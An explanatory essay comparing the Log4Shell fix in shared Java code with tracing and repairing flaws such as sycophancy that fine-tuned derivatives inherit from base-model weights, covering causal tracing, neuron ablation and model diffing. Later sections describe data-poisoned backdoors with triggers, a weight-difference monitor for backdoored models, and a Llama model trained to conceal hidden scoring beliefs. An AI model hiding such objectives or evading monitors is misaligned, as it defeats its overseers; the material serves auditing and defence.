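# Where the software dependency analogy fails for flaws inherited through neural network weights

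## How a flaw in shared code is fixed, and how models inherit from a base model

A base model is a trained AI model that other developers use as the starting point for their own. Training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers who want a model for a particular job therefore usually download an existing one and train it further. The result is called a derivative. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in an August 2026 report quoted by the advisory firm Constellation Research, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba puts the total above 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*.

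Derivatives inherit much of what the base model can do, and they can inherit its flaws as well. If a base model is sycophantic, meaning that it drops a correct answer when the user objects without offering new evidence, thousands of models that descend from it may do the same. This looks much like a bug in a shared library of ready-made code, which becomes a bug in every program that uses the library. Programmers have a well-established routine for fixing such a bug at the source and passing the fix along. Can a flawed base model and its descendants be fixed in the same way?

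Here, "vulnerability" means a defect in program code that an attacker can exploit, and "flaw" means an unwanted behaviour that a model shows at some rate on some inputs.

### Dependencies

A library that a program uses is called a dependency. The program's developers choose its direct dependencies. Those libraries may use other libraries, which are the program's indirect dependencies, and the developers may never have heard of them. The developers list the direct dependencies in a file, and a build tool reads the list, downloads each library and whatever it needs, and assembles the program.

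Log4j, a free package that Java programs use to record their own activity, shows how far one library can spread this way. After researchers disclosed a severe vulnerability in it in December 2021, Google (2021) surveyed Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, and found more than 17,000 affected packages, about 4% of the store. Google's first count was 35,863, but it included packages that used only a harmless companion component. Most packages in that first count depended on Log4j indirectly. For over 80% of them, the vulnerable code was more than one level down, and for some it was nine levels down.

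### The Log4Shell fix in five steps

The vulnerability, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, began as a feature that a volunteer offered to the Log4j project in July 2013. The project's maintainers reviewed and accepted the code, which let the library look up data through JNDI, a standard Java interface for fetching things by name from a directory, including one on another machine. But Log4j also carried out lookups that it found in the messages it logged. Into any field that the program logged, such as a user name, attackers could type a lookup expression that pointed to a server they controlled. Log4j would contact the server, load code from it and run it.

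The first step in fixing this was to locate the faulty feature. On 24 November 2021 an engineer on Alibaba's cloud security team emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the email described the problem, included a working demonstration and pointed to the vulnerable code. The flaw was located so precisely that users who could not upgrade could instead delete one file, the JndiLookup class, from the package, as the Foundation explained in *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*. Deleting it stopped the attacker's code from running but left some lesser problems with lookups.

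Log4j's maintainers next compared past versions of the code, all of which they keep, to find when the feature was added. It first appeared in version 2.0-beta9, which made every release from that one up to 2.14.1 suspect, apart from a few security releases on older branches. The earlier 1.x series had no lookups, so it was not vulnerable to this particular attack. Apache later listed the affected versions as exact numerical ranges, extended to cover every release before 2.17.0 outside the patched older branches. A developer can tell from the version number of any copy of Log4j whether it is affected, without running it.

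Programmers can also compare versions line by line with a tool called a diff, which prints the lines that one version has and another lacks. openSUSE's *File CVE-2021-44228.patch of Package log4j.22170* is such a list, made when that Linux distribution carried Apache's fix back to the older version 2.13.0. The method that performed JNDI lookups was originally a single line, which passed the requested name to the directory and returned whatever came back. The patch added nearly fifty lines of checks before it. They stop the lookup if the request uses a protocol outside an approved list, if it points to an unapproved directory server (by default, any machine but the local one), or if the answer would make Java build anything beyond a few basic types of data. A request that passes the checks reaches the original line, which is unchanged. In the official release, 2.15.0, Apache also switched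 off lookups inside log messages by default.

The same patch contains six tests, which start a small directory server on the programmer's own machine, store objects in it and try to look them up. Three pass only if looking up a malicious object returns nothing, and the other three pass only if a legitimate lookup still works. One supporting file exists only to make a test fail if the file's code ever runs.

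The first fix was incomplete despite good tests. Within days, researchers found that version 2.15.0 was still open to attack in certain unusual configurations, and on 13 December Apache released 2.16.0, which removed message lookups altogether. Versions 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 fixed two more vulnerabilities found that month. Each correction, like the first, was made at a specific place in the code and applied from a specific version number.

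Apache made Log4j 2.15.0 public on 10 December, and from then on every project that depended on Log4j could pull the new release. JavaScript developers, as Google explains, commonly ask for any version within an open range, so the next build fetches the newest one automatically, while Java developers tend to name one exact version, which somebody has to edit. When projects depend on Log4j indirectly, the ones closest to it must usually update first, followed by the ones that depend on them. Many projects were slow to update, but none had to understand JNDI or write their own patch, because the new release replaced the old one and the rest of each program stayed the same.

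### Weights, training and derivatives

A model's behaviour is learned in training rather than written out in code. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. The ordinary code around a model mostly does the arithmetic, and the model's answers depend on the weights.

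Developers train a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most computing power. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, with text or other data from across the internet. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions, through several rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer may fine-tune on worked examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

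The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "base model" for the model that pretraining produces. On model-sharing sites, the term covers any model that someone builds on. This broader sense is better for tracing inheritance, since people often start from a model already trained as an assistant. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) mapped 143 models of the Qwen 2.5-7B family and found that the one with the most links to others was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

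A little notation makes the inheritance exact. Write W for the base model's weights, as one long list of numbers. Fine-tuning begins with a copy of that list and changes the numbers in it. Write D for the derivative's weights and Δ (delta) for what fine-tuning added, which may be negative. Then

D = W + Δ

where the addition goes number by number. If some weight is 0.8312 in the base model and 0.8297 in the derivative, its entry in Δ is −0.0015. Anyone who has both models can compute Δ by subtraction, as long as the two have the same layout.

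This equation splits the derivative's weights into an old part and a new part, but the derivative's behaviour doesn't divide that way. A network applies nonlinear functions between layers, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of many others. In general, the output of W + Δ is not the output of W plus the output of Δ, and there may be no fact of the matter about which part produced a given answer.

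Derivatives can have derivatives. If a second developer fine-tunes D, the result is W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and the base model is its grandparent, much as Log4j was an indirect dependency of programs whose developers had not chosen it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally describes such a family as a tree in which the pretrained model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent, from whose weights its own training began. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that models in the same tree clearly resembled one another, but that two children of the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child. The study measured traits recorded in the models' descriptions, such as metadata, rather than the models' behavior, so it can't settle whether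 models in the same family share flaws.

### Adapters, merging and distillation

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it leaves the developer with a complete new model to store. An adapter takes fewer resources because the developer freezes W and trains only a small set of added weights. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind, each added piece is the product of two thin tables of numbers. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA can adjust it with a 4,096 by 16 table and a 16 by 4,096 table, which together have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% as many. Their product is a full-size Δ, but it is limited to fairly simple patterns of change.

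Adapters are now the most common type of derivative for some model families. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset of counts from June 2026, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 94,320 are adapters and 28,908 are fine-tuned models. Most of the rest are quantized copies, which store the same weights at lower precision to save memory. For Meta's models, however, the dataset lists more fine-tuned models (21,056) than adapters (13,225).

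Merging makes a new model without any training. The developer takes several models with the same layout and averages their weights, so that a merged model has two or more parents and no longer fits a simple tree. Suppose both parents descend from W, and the developer mixes them in shares a and b that add up to 1. The merged weights are

a(W + Δ₁) + b(W + Δ₂) = W + aΔ₁ + bΔ₂

Averaging dilutes what each round of fine-tuning added, while the common base comes through at full strength.

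Distillation passes on a model's behaviour but not its weights. A developer collects the answers of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. The student has its own starting weights. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a student picks up a flaw from its teacher, subtracting the teacher's weights from the student's won't help trace it, and often the subtraction isn't possible because the two models have different numbers of weights.

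### References and altered copies

The first difficulty with the software analogy is that a program usually refers to its library, while a fully fine-tuned model contains an altered copy of its base model. The library remains separate, with its own name and version number, so the build tool can replace one version with another. (Some projects paste library code into their own and lose this advantage.) The model's file stores the sums D = W + Δ, with no separate W that a tool could replace.

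Hugging Face has a field where developers can state which base model they used, but the derivative runs the same if they leave it blank. By contrast, a program that needs Log4j will normally fail to build if a programmer deletes Log4j from the list of dependencies. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on the site named a parent. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that the field is also unverified, although its method, like several others, can often recover a model's parentage from the weights.

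Adapters are closer to software in this respect, because a developer can publish the adapter alone, as a small file to be loaded with a named base model. The user then has to get W separately. If W changed, the adapter may or may not still work, because its numbers were fitted to the old W.

### Malicious files are a different problem

Some dangers of downloading a model are unrelated to its learned weights. Certain file formats, including Python's widely used "pickle" format, can contain instructions that the computer runs while loading the file. An attacker can hide malware in those instructions, and it will run before the victim has used the model. Ordinary software remedies apply to this problem. Scanners can search the file for suspicious instructions, and developers can switch to formats that store only numbers. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes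 that publishers also sign their models with Sigstore, a system already used for open-source software, so that users can tell whether someone has replaced the file.

None of this addresses a behavioural flaw. A sycophantic model can arrive in a file free of hostile code and with a valid signature, because the signature only confirms that these are the weights the publisher released. Poisoned training data is an intermediate case. It is a deliberate attack that signed records of the training data could help to trace, but the damage ends up in the weights. An attacker might use it to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and a scanner looking for hostile code would not detect it.

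Each of the five steps that dealt with Log4Shell has to be tested on flaws of this sort, starting with whether anyone can find where a flaw is in the weights.

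## Finding where a flaw sits in the weights

Programmers can trace a vulnerability in code to a specific place because a program is a list of separate instructions, and the computer carries out only some of them on any given run. They can stop the program when it goes wrong and see the file and line. The Log4Shell vulnerability was traced so precisely that users could block the attacker's code by deleting one file.

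A standard language model leaves no such trail. It passes the input through every layer and uses nearly all of its weights to produce each word, whether the answer is good or bad, so checking which parts ran usually won't help a developer find the source of a sycophantic answer. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because they send each word through only a few of many sub-networks.

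A flaw in weights is also a less definite target than a software bug. Log4j either contacted the attacker's server or it didn't, but a flaw in weights is measured as a rate. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) asked Qwen3.5-2B, a small Alibaba model, 30 factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. The model gave in on 11 out of 30 (36.7%). With the same weights, it kept its answer on the other 19, and a different set of questions might have produced a different rate.

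Often the behaviour doesn't violate any written standard, either. Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, but these can't settle every case. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models requests with an awkward premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. There was no answer key, so the models sorted the responses into categories by vote, and no model voted on its own responses. On a sample of responses, the judges reproduced the original label 96.3% of the time when they saw a note on what the request was meant to probe, and 86.6% of the time without it. Any search for where such a behaviour sits in the weights starts from labels like these.

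### Superposition

Even a sharply defined flaw may share its weights with other behaviours. Researchers often treat a network's internal state at a given layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept or behaviour (a "feature") as a direction in that space. The further the state lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Deleting one feature may therefore alter others that overlap with it.

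A small example shows the cost. Suppose a network has only two dimensions and has to fit in three behaviours: sycophancy (A), politeness (B) and readiness to correct a mistake (C). It can space them evenly, as arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

We read how strongly a behaviour is present by multiplying the state by that behaviour's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the results. If the state is exactly B, the reading for B is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

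The developer now projects out A, which means deleting the part of the state that lies along A. Here that sets the first entry to zero. B becomes (0, 0.866), and its reading falls to 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75. C falls to 0.75 for the same reason. In removing sycophancy, the developer has also weakened politeness and self-correction by a quarter each.

Worse, B and C now point in exactly opposite directions, so they cancel when both are present. Each then gives a reading of zero, down from 0.5 before the change.

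In general, if the angle between the deleted direction and another one is θ, the other keeps 1 − cos²θ of its strength. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and if the cosine between two directions is 0.1, deleting one removes only 1% of the other's strength. So the example exaggerates the damage to any single behaviour. In a real model, though, one direction may overlap slightly with many others, and nobody has a full list of them to check.

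### Causal tracing

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, the best-known method of searching for a location. It works on activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next.

The method asks where in the network a model recalls a fact. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then runs the model in three ways:

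1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, and the researcher saves the activations for every word at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but pastes one saved activation back in, at one word and one layer, and lets the rest of the network carry on from there.

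If the pasted activation carries the missing information, the probability of "Seattle" recovers. The usual measure is the share of the loss that comes back:

effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

If the probability rose to 0.5, for instance, the effect would be about 0.54. Repeating the last run for every word and layer produces a map of where the information travels. A single layer often contributes too little to notice, so researchers usually restore a block of five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which makes the map less precise.

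The two main parts of each layer in a language model are attention, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each word separately. The strongest effects of interest, averaged over many facts, appeared in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the last word of the subject ("Needle"). Meng's group used this result to design ROME, a knowledge editing method. Knowledge editing changes selected weights directly so that the model gives a different answer on a particular fact. ROME changes one MLP, in a layer chosen from the averaged tracing results. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were.

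### Tracing and editing

In 2023 Hase's group tested whether tracing shows where to edit. If it does, edits should succeed most at the layers where the tracing effect is largest. The group took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and separately used ROME to write a false answer into each of those layers.

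Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing indicated a fact was stored. At layer 6, ROME's default for the model tested, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range where ROME and a related method normally edit, but edits within that range still worked.

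Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. At every other layer tested, ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible change, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a flaw. Across these conditions, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

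Their suggested explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give one example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits this. They used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT2-XL, an older model. Before the edit, signs of "South Africa" first appeared among the model's leading candidates at layer 39. After it, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit seems to have added a new route to an answer without rewriting the old one.

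Later work is mixed, but *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is more favourable to localisation, at least when it is done carefully. For a set of facts about athletes, it found that manually choosing which parts of the model to edit did less damage to the model's other abilities than choosing them by causal tracing. Manual selection was also the only approach whose effect carried over fully to multiple-choice questions. The 2023 result may therefore reflect the limits of one way of locating facts more than the limits of localisation in general.

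Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right, as most language models do. Tracing and two other methods of locating facts agreed closely on which layers mattered. In one model, LLaDA, those layers were also the best ones to edit (rank correlation 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. These figures are averages over facts, so even LLaDA's high correlation doesn't overturn the fact-by-fact result.

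The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the wording of the prompt. When Benz and colleagues asked GPT2-XL in three ways where the Eiffel Tower is, tracing pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20, though they give only a few examples. A bug in a program stays in the same file when the user rephrases the input.

In all these studies, nobody knows where the facts really are, so researchers can only compare one method's results with another's. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by storing facts in known weights. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, split into six groups, and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Then they ran three methods of unlearning, which tries to make a model stop showing particular knowledge, and checked which weights each method had changed.

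The score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the right places ranks above one from elsewhere, so guessing scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the location scored 0.915. Yet the method that scored 0.515 suppressed the addresses almost as well, so a model can stop giving an answer even when the developer has changed mostly the wrong weights.

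Random scattering is an unnatural way to store a fact, and it puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage, although Boglioni and colleagues found no improvement when they looked only inside the selected components. They did not run causal tracing themselves, but one of their methods took its choice of layers from earlier tracing work.

### Behaviours that depend on one direction or a few neurons

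Some behaviours are much easier to locate. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered 42 of Jalal-Kamali's 100 awkward requests with a clarifying question. To find what set these cases apart, Jalal-Kamali recorded the activations at layer 40, just before the model began its reply. Jalal-Kamali then took the average for prompts that led to a clarifying question, subtracted the average for the others, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. This was done with half the prompts and tested on the other half, and then repeated with the halves swapped.

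Removing the direction uses the same operation as in the three-arrow example. If h is the model's internal state,

h → h − (h · v)v

deletes the part of h that lies along v. The clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 test prompts to 9, and with the halves swapped, from 23 of 50 to 5. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. Adding the direction instead raised the rate from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it strongly enough brought the rate to zero. The directions from the two halves were also very similar, with a cosine of 0.82. This is good evidence that one direction carried most of the behaviour, but 9 and 5 cases survived its removal.

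Liu and colleagues worked with neurons, the individual processing units inside an MLP. They ranked each one by a product:

importance = c × Δa

Here c measures how strongly the neuron's outgoing weights push the model's first word towards "No" and away from "Yes". Δa is the change in the neuron's activity when the user's claim changes from correct to wrong. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to this change and influences the answer.

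Few findings come closer to locating a flaw in the weights than one from Qwen3.5-2B. Switching off 20 of the model's roughly 147,000 neurons reduced cases of sycophancy in one test from 11 out of 30 to none. The model then replied that it was sure and repeated the correct answer.

However, those neurons also helped the model correct false claims. On 200 questions that each contained one, the model corrected the user 51.5% of the time, but never did so after the researchers switched off ten of the neurons. The neurons apparently made the model question whatever had just been stated, which helps when the user is wrong but hurts when the model has just given the right answer. A finer map wouldn't separate these two uses because they share one mechanism, whereas the overlap in the three-arrow example is a side effect of limited space.

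The result was also weaker in the larger Qwen3-4B, where switching off 50 neurons cut the sycophancy rate from 60% to 16.7%. Of the eight behaviours the researchers tested in that model, only sycophancy and the refusal of harmful requests changed when they switched off the highest-ranked neurons. The six that didn't change included factual recall and the choice of language.

### Activations, weights and other routes

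"We found where the behaviour is" can mean several things. Jalal-Kamali found a direction in the activations. To build its removal into the model permanently, a developer would have to change the weights that produce those activations. For every table of weights W that writes into the internal state, the change would be

W → W − v(vᵀW)

where vᵀW is the part of the table's output that lies along v. In Llama 3.3 70B, that means tables in all 80 layers. Jalal-Kamali likewise had to delete the direction at every layer, because later layers could otherwise write it back. A behaviour can occupy a single direction in the activations and still depend on weights throughout the model.

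Neurons are closer to a location in the weights, since a developer can switch one off by setting its outgoing weights to zero. But the weights where a developer can stop a behaviour may not be the ones that training changed to produce it. When Liu's group compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training, every change above their cut-off was in the attention weights, and none coincided with the 50 neurons they had identified. Post-training seems to have sent new signals through existing neurons, though the comparison may have missed changes below the cut-off. Comparing a model with its ancestor also has other difficulties.

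Showing that nothing else produces the behaviour is harder still. Liu's group switched off 50 neurons that shaped refusals in Qwen3-4B and gave the model 520 harmful requests. The form of the response changed in 80% of cases, but the model complied with only three requests, adding disclaimers to all three answers. It often replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. A second mechanism did much the same job as the one they had found. That backup was useful here, but a flaw could also have one.

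Programmers can also miss part of a flaw, as Apache's incomplete first fix for Log4Shell showed, but they can search the source code for every place that calls a function. Developers working with a model mostly have to run more tests, and these can miss a flaw too. Finding no sycophancy in 30 questions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

### Training a model to keep knowledge in one place

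If a flaw's location is hard to find after training, developers could choose the location in advance. In ordinary training, every example may adjust every weight. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a few weights in each layer for one subject and blocked examples of that subject from changing any other weights. They also switched off the reserved weights during some of the other examples, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

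They did this for biology in a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. Zeroing this part removed much of the model's knowledge of biology, and further training on biology took 350 steps to restore it, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. Reserving part of the model slowed its learning of everything else by 6%.

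Training can mostly confine a subject to reserved weights even when the labels are imperfect. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, some weights were reserved for Spanish, the subject to remove. Although 144 million tokens (words and word pieces) of Spanish were unlabelled, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Shilov and colleagues found that once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights.

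Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied a similar approach to larger models, with up to 5 billion weights. They added a small removable module for each of four subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training the model on its subject. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the idea to passages that a model memorizes. The idea may also work for existing models, since *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes further training that moves hazardous knowledge into removable sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model.

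These methods depend on someone choosing what to isolate and labelling at least some of the examples that teach it. That is feasible for virology but harder for sycophancy, which has no subject matter and may be encouraged by examples that look like ordinary polite conversation. Developers also tend to discover flaws after training, when it is too late to reserve a place for them in the weights. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training preserves or erodes the separation, which matters for a base model that thousands of people will fine-tune.

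Still, this work makes it hard to argue that behaviour in a neural network is inherently diffuse. How diffuse it is varies from model to model. Switching off 50 refusal neurons cut the measured leaning towards refusal by 61% in Qwen3-4B, 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Developers can also change this deliberately through training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used Shilov's method for different fractions of the training steps, which produced models that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. The more entangled the knowledge was, the more unlearning damaged the knowledge it was meant to preserve.

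## Comparing two versions of a model

When a program starts to misbehave after an update, programmers usually read a diff of the old and new versions rather than the whole program. A reader who knows Java can explain what each line added in the Log4j patch checks. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use this practice as the pattern for model diffing, a set of methods for working out how two related models differ in behaviour or internal workings. They suggest that model diffing might have revealed, before release, that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly sycophantic.

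Subtracting one set of weights from another is as easy as printing a diff. For a fully fine-tuned derivative with 8 billion weights, the result is 8 billion numbers, most of them small. The file contains no explanation of what each weight does or how its change affects the model's answers.

### Swapping two hidden units

The size of a weight difference isn't a reliable guide either. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The output adds up what the two units pass on, each multiplied by another weight:

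output = 2 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

An input of 3 gives 6, and an input of −1 gives 5. Now swap the two units, along with their weights:

| Weight | Original | Swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to unit 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Input to unit 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 1 to output | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Unit 2 to output | 5 | 2 | −3 |

Every weight has changed, some by more than their original size, but the network still gives the same output as the original for every input, including 6 for an input of 3 and 5 for an input of −1. Changing a single weight in the original from 5 to 5.1 is a far smaller change to the weights, yet it alters the output for every negative input.

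Code has a mild version of this problem. If a programmer moves a function from the top of a file to the bottom, the diff is long even though the program does the same thing as before, but a reader can recognise the moved lines. Reordered units in a large model are harder to recognise because they are only numbers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that reordering them makes the weight difference large in every direction.

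Fine-tuning doesn't normally reorder units, because it starts from a copy of the base model and adjusts its weights in small steps. The seventh unit of a layer in the derivative still corresponds to the seventh unit of that layer in the base model, so the difference between the two models' weights can be informative. Separately pretrained models have no such correspondence, even if their layouts are identical.

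### The main directions of a weight difference

The weights in a layer form tables, and a table of differences may follow a simpler pattern than its size suggests. A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of simple patterns, with the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is the pattern of incoming activity that triggers the change, u is the direction the change adds to the model's internal state, and σ is its strength. Suppose the difference is a table with 1.8 and 0 in the first row and 2.4 and 0 in the second. This equals 3 (σ) times the column (0.6, 0.8) (u) times the row (1, 0) (v). Whenever the first incoming unit is active, this layer of the fine-tuned model adds three times that activity along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

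Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor for fine-tuned models on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the derivative's in the two tables that write to the internal state, one in the attention part and one in the MLP.
2. Decompose both differences and keep the 20 strongest directions u from each, which makes 40 per layer.
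3. Run the derivative on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations line up with each direction, as a range from lowest to highest.
4. Flag any later input that pushes the activations outside one of these ranges.

Examining the difference between two versions' weights doesn't require an example of the unwanted behaviour, which is an advantage with backdoors. By contrast, in one backdoored model, a common method that looks for structure in the activations alone separated the prompts containing the trigger when it had 313 of them, but failed when it had only 10.

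Across nine sets of backdoored models, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts the first time they appeared, and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It was less consistent on three models whose makers had tried to erase a subject by unlearning, detecting 36% to 95% of questions about that subject.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on commercial models, comparing the released assistants of the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families with the pretrained models they were built from. It found directions related to mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological content and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so they could trace findings for that family back to the data. This comes fairly close to reading a diff of real post-training. However, they interpreted each direction by looking at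 the conversations that activated it most, so they would have missed any behaviour that never came up in those conversations.

### Activation differences on ordinary text

Activations offer another thing to subtract. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the same 10,000 pieces of web text to a base model and its derivative. They looked only at the first five tokens of each text, and only at the middle layer. For each of the five positions j, they computed

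δⱼ = average of (derivative's activations − base model's activations)

over all the texts. Whatever depends on a particular text tends to cancel out in the average, and what remains is a constant lean that fine-tuning gave the model.

To interpret this lean, they then converted it into a ranked list of the tokens it makes more likely. They also added a multiple of it to the derivative's activations while the model answered unrelated requests, which exaggerates what fine-tuning taught. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the list included tokens such as "culinary", and the exaggerated version answered an unrelated request with baking instructions. None of the web text had been chosen for its connection with baking.

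To measure how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 derivatives had learned. With five chances to question the two models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the derivatives. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. Both agents did worse on details. The agent with the results earned one of the top two of five grades for 30% of the derivatives, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

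These derivatives were unusually easy cases because each model's training examples all shared one subject. A model can do slightly better on such data by favouring that subject in every context, and the method detects this constant bias. Mixing in ordinary text equal to just a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents on average failed to identify even the general subject. Broad post-training left little or no trace, so the method may struggle to find flaws that have no subject of their own, such as sycophancy.

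### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only what comes out of the two models. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each token v and each piece of preceding text x, Diff Mining computes

change(v, x) = derivative's logit for v − base model's logit for v

Suppose both models are given half a sentence about the weather and both output "rain" as the next word. The base model gives "cake" a logit of −2.0, and the derivative gives it −0.5. Ordinary testing would miss this increase of 1.5 because the visible answers are the same.

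One such rise could be due to chance, so the method looks for tokens whose logits rise repeatedly. For each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks every token by how many of these 30,000 lists it appears on. The two models must share a vocabulary, but the method doesn't require examining their internals.

This worked better than average activation differences at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, from pure fine-tuning data to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. They also ran it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 odd beliefs about what earns an AI model a high score in training, and then trained to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even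 where it doesn't belong. The choice of text also mattered, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the texts included other languages.

A list of tokens does not describe how a model behaves. "Calcium" and "copper" ranked highly because the model believed that answers mentioning a chemical element should give its atomic number. Kocher and colleagues could connect the tokens to that belief because they had the list of 52 beliefs. An auditor with only the tokens would have learned that fine-tuning involved chemistry, but would have had to question the model to discover the rest.

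### Training a model to describe its own changes

A description in plain language would be much closer to what a programmer gets from a diff. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get one from the fine-tuned model itself. They made 4,760 small weight differences, each teaching a model to bring up one topic whenever a message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter on 4,660 of these to make a fine-tuned model answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly when the adapter was added.

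The adapter's answers for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 on a five-point accuracy scale across the 100 weight differences held back for testing. The same models scored 1.21 when asked without the adapter. A second adapter, trained to summarise the news stories a model had been fine-tuned on, scored 4.22.

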